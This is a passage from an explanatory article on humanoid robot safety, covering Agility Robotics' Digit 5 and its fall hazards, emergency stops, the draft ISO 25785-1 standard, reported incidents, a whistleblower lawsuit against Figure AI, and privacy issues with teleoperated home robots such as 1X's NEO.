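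Digit 5 uses vision-based sensors and AI software to detect people. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* describes how it moves aside or stands still when someone is some distance away, and can sit down if they come very close. It also gives visual and audible signals before moving. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, a separate safety controller triggers these responses.

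The graded response makes sense in a busy aisle. If 60 people walked past every hour and the robot spent 10 seconds sitting down and getting up for each one, it would lose a sixth of its working time. Managers would then have a reason to let people get closer before the robot reacted.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this so far:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Digits have worked over 65,000 hours | Company figure, from robots behind barriers |
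| An earlier Digit passed a safety evaluation | Company's account of a test at one site |
| Digit 5 detects people and stops or sits | Company statements and a promotional video |
| Digit 5 will carry the CE mark needed for sale in the EU | Company expectation |

The safety evaluation is the closest thing to an independent check. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that an OSHA-recognized test laboratory inspected an earlier version of Digit at an online retailer's warehouse and passed it. Agility doesn't name the laboratory. It acknowledges that such evaluations apply only to the site inspected, but it also calls Digit "regulatory-approved", which is an overstatement because OSHA recognizes the laboratories and doesn't approve the robots they inspect.

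Agility Robotics has also been optimistic about its progress. In March 2026 it said it was on track to deliver a robot that could work safely near people that year. It now expects to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027, with general sales by the end of that year. In an interview with McKinsey before the unveiling, the company said of working safely near people, "we have solved it". At the unveiling, its chief technology officer said the company was still building its safety case, and he wouldn't say exactly which sensors the robot uses.

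The 65,000 hours could still be useful if Agility published how often its robots fell. Even with no falls in that time, by the rule of three from the previous section, the true rate could still be one every 21,700 hours. A warehouse with 150 robots working 20 hours a day would log that many hours in about a week. Digit 5 also has redesigned legs and weighs 129 kg, about twice as much as an earlier Digit, so its predecessors' record may not apply to it.

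### Why cutting the power isn't enough

When a fixed arm loses power, brakes hold its joints in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the distance its centre of gravity drops. Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall. Assume that its centre of gravity is 1 metre above the floor when it stands and 15 centimetres above the floor when it lies flat. A fall then releases

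129 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 1,080 joules.

For comparison, the force limit for a brief impact on the chest, given in the section on robot arms, corresponds to about 1.6 joules. Most of the energy of a fall would go into the floor and the robot's own body, but if just 1% went into someone's chest, that would be about seven times as much energy as the limit allows.

A supervisor couldn't react in time either. If the robot locked its joints and toppled like a pole from a lean of 5 degrees, it would hit the floor in about 1.3 seconds, less than half the average takeover time in the driving experiments. It could land on anyone within 1.8 metres, or further away if its arms were raised.

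Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Agility next added a controller on board and a "category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* says this lets Digit stop without falling over. Agility still decided that it couldn't guarantee the safety of people nearby and kept the barriers.

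A category 1 stop on a humanoid is safe only if some of the software that moves the robot still works. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the earlier Digit's safety controller provides functions at performance level d, the usual requirement for robot arms. But however reliable the controller is, it can only trigger a stop, and the legs and balance software have to carry it out. If a knee motor has failed, or the balance software caused the problem, the robot may fall anyway. A fixed arm doesn't have this weakness, because its safety controller can override a bad learned policy by removing power.

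Digit 5 also relies on AI to detect people. Agility says the robot will run its "safe human detection functions" on an Nvidia computer. This puts AI inside the safety function, the hardest arrangement to certify. If the detector uses machine learning, Agility will probably need an outside assessor under the Machinery Regulation before it can sell the robot in the EU. Part of Nvidia's safety software was only in early access when Nvidia announced it.

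### Sitting, collapsing, wheels and cameras

Sitting reduces the energy of a fall. If it lowers Digit 5's centre of gravity to 50 centimetres, a fall from there releases about 440 joules instead of 1,080. A robot that can stay seated without power can also switch off its motors safely. But if the robot needs half a second to detect a person and two seconds to sit, someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 4 metres before it is seated. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. In a real warehouse, that person might be only 2 metres away when the robot first detects them.

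Neura Robotics, a German company, has a different plan for its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1. Its founder told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The fall releases as much energy as toppling would, though the remaining joints can absorb some of it on the way down. The main benefit is that the robot lands on a small patch of floor instead of on someone a metre and a half away. A person kneeling beside it would still be in danger.

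Other companies avoid the problem by using wheels. Dexmate, in California, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of gravity low. If the edge of the base is 30 centimetres from the middle, a robot with its centre of gravity 40 centimetres up has to tilt 37 degrees before it tips over. With the centre of gravity 1 metre up, it tips at 17 degrees. But most wheeled robots can't climb stairs or step over things. They can still run into people, and the mobile robots in American injury reports mainly broke legs and feet.

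Wheels are safer than legs on flat warehouse floors, so the case for legs depends on how much of the work needs them. Agility argues that legs let Digit 5 use the same aisles, doorways and workstations as people, but a narrow wheeled robot with long arms could use many of them too.

Sensors mounted in the room can help any of these robots. A ceiling camera can detect someone behind a shelf whom the robot's own sensors would miss. Fort Robotics, in Philadelphia, makes controllers that combine information, such as a person's location and posture, from several sources so that the robot can slow down or change course instead of stopping. The robot needs a safe response for when the connection drops, as Agility found with its external controller. Room sensors also don't help a robot that walks into a part of the building without them.

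### ISO 25785-1, the standard for robots that must balance

ISO is preparing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that fall over without power. It would cover industrial mobile robots with what ISO calls "actively controlled stability", whatever their number of legs, wheels and arms. This includes a robot that balances on two wheels but not a humanoid upper body on a stable four-wheeled base. Agility, which proposed the standard, avoids the word "humanoid" in this context because the word is vague. The definition also suits the hazard, since a robot's tendency to fall doesn't depend on whether it looks human.

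ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They aim to publish the standard around May 2028. In June 2026 the text was still a committee draft, and ISO's member countries have to vote on it before publication. If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will go on general sale several months before the standard is published.

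The standard will cover only industrial environments, which a related ISO draft defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A home or a shop floor open to customers would fall outside that definition. DIN, the German standards body, lists further exclusions for the planned European version, including underground use, corrosive or explosive surroundings, and dangerous loads such as molten metal. Yet some companies promote humanoids for such places. Noble Machines is developing a two-legged robot for mines and other rugged sites, and argues that the robot protects workers by taking their place near toxic chemicals. That is a good argument for using a robot, but the new standard may not help a mine decide whether its remaining workers can safely stand near it.

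Until 2028, makers have to combine older standards. Agility's list includes ISO 12100 for assessing risks, ISO 13849 for the reliability of safety controls, ISO 10218 for industrial robots and the American R15.08 for industrial mobile robots. An engineer can use these to identify falling as a hazard and to specify a reliable controller, but none was written for a machine that needs power to stay upright. A customer therefore has to either judge whether the maker's evidence about falls is good enough or keep the barrier.

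Agility is helping to write ISO 25785-1 and a related American technical report. Its involvement is useful because it has more experience with humanoids in factories than most companies, but it also has an interest in requirements that its own robot can meet. Its co-founder Shelton (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data", and Agility could start by publishing the number of falls in those 65,000 hours.

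### Incidents and a lawsuit

The humanoid makers that Mint contacted said they knew of no one who had been seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. This is mildly reassuring but weaker than an injury record, because companies may not hear about every accident and have little reason to look for them. The makers were also describing a period when many industrial humanoids worked behind barriers. The number of people near these robots will grow quickly. China alone produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*.

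There have been incidents, but there is little public evidence about them. Mint mentions two that spread widely online: a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China, and another danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, reportedly in California. Neither clip is enough to establish a cause. A robot playing back a fixed dance can kick a child without any software fault if it can't detect the child. For the restaurant, it would help to know whether the staff had an emergency stop within reach and knew how to use it. Agility argues that such accidents show the makers haven't prioritized safety. Agility competes with those makers, but it is right that a robot dancing among children needs more protection than one in a laboratory.

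Falls are probably under-represented in these clips, given the harm they could do. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids and sorted them into 12 types. The most common was a fall onto a person (18 events), followed by a strike from the arm or torso (15). Half the events came from online videos and the rest from research papers and demonstration reports, so the counts reflect what people film and study more than how often workers get hurt. About 73% of the events had two or more warning signs within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, such as a slipping foot followed by a sudden twist of the torso. That might be enough time for a robot to brace itself, but not for a bystander to get out of the way.

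Robert Gruendel, who had led product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025, claiming that it fired him for raising safety concerns. His complaint says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

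The complaint and the reply both come from parties with a stake in the outcome, so neither settles why Gruendel lost his job. The claim about the robot's strength is easier to assess. A machine that can lift heavy boxes quickly can also hit hard, and test data would show how much force it delivers on impact.

### A remote operator in the home

A humanoid is harder to make safe in a home than in a factory. An employer can train workers, mark the floor and keep visitors out, but a household may have a toddler, a dog, loose rugs and guests who have never seen the robot. Agility says home use will require more advanced technology and much more evidence of safety, and it plans to start with industrial use.

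1X, a company with Norwegian roots, targeted homes first. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid with a soft covering, at $20,000. NEO weighs about 30 kg. If its centre of gravity drops 80 centimetres in a fall, it releases about 235 joules, roughly a fifth as much as Digit 5. This lower energy is an advantage of a light robot, but 235 joules is still dangerous for a small child underneath it.

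NEO's learned policy can't do every chore, so the owner can arrange for a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset to look through the robot's cameras and control it. This is teleoperation, unlike Waymo's remote assistance. The sessions also give 1X recordings for training the policy, so NEO may later do the same chores without remote help.

At launch, 1X said that operators could connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners could put rooms off limits and have people blurred in the operator's view. These protections are sensible, but a guest, a cleaner or a teenager in the house hasn't agreed to let a stranger look at them through the robot's cameras. Blurring hides their faces but not a letter on the table or the layout of the bedrooms. The owner can also easily forget having given consent in an app by the time an operator connects, so the robot should ask again at the start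 of each session, in a way that everyone in the room notices.

People also need to know who is in control to judge how much to trust the robot. Suppose a remote operator does 15 of the month's 20 dishwasher loads without breaking anything, while the learned policy does the other five and breaks a glass in one of them. An owner who can't tell the two apart sees a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, above the 90% threshold for ordinary glasses in the first section, but the policy succeeded in only 80% of its loads. Five loads are too few for a reliable estimate, but the owner would still be wrong to credit the policy with the operator's work. A light on the robot could show when an operator is connected, and a log could list whether the operator or the policy did each chore and how it went.

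A resident who shouts "stop" also needs to know whether the software or a remote operator has to respond, and should have a physical stop control that works in either case. Even when an operator is controlling it, the robot has to balance by itself, because an internet connection can slow down or fail at any moment. If the connection drops, the robot has to move to a safe posture.

Remote control also gives attackers a way in. Shelton told the subcommittee that security researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid that would let an outsider take it over, and that the robot continuously sent data to a remote server. He leads a competitor's board and was warning senators about Chinese companies, but the risk applies to any robot with cameras, arms and an internet connection. An attacker who took over a humanoid in a home could unlock the front door as well as spy on the family.

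China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids in December 2026. According to Global Times, it would require informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data and deletion of data within set time limits. Robots would also have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on. That rule would protect people from mistaking a robot for a person, but someone living with a remotely operated robot also needs to be told when a person is watching them and moving the robot.
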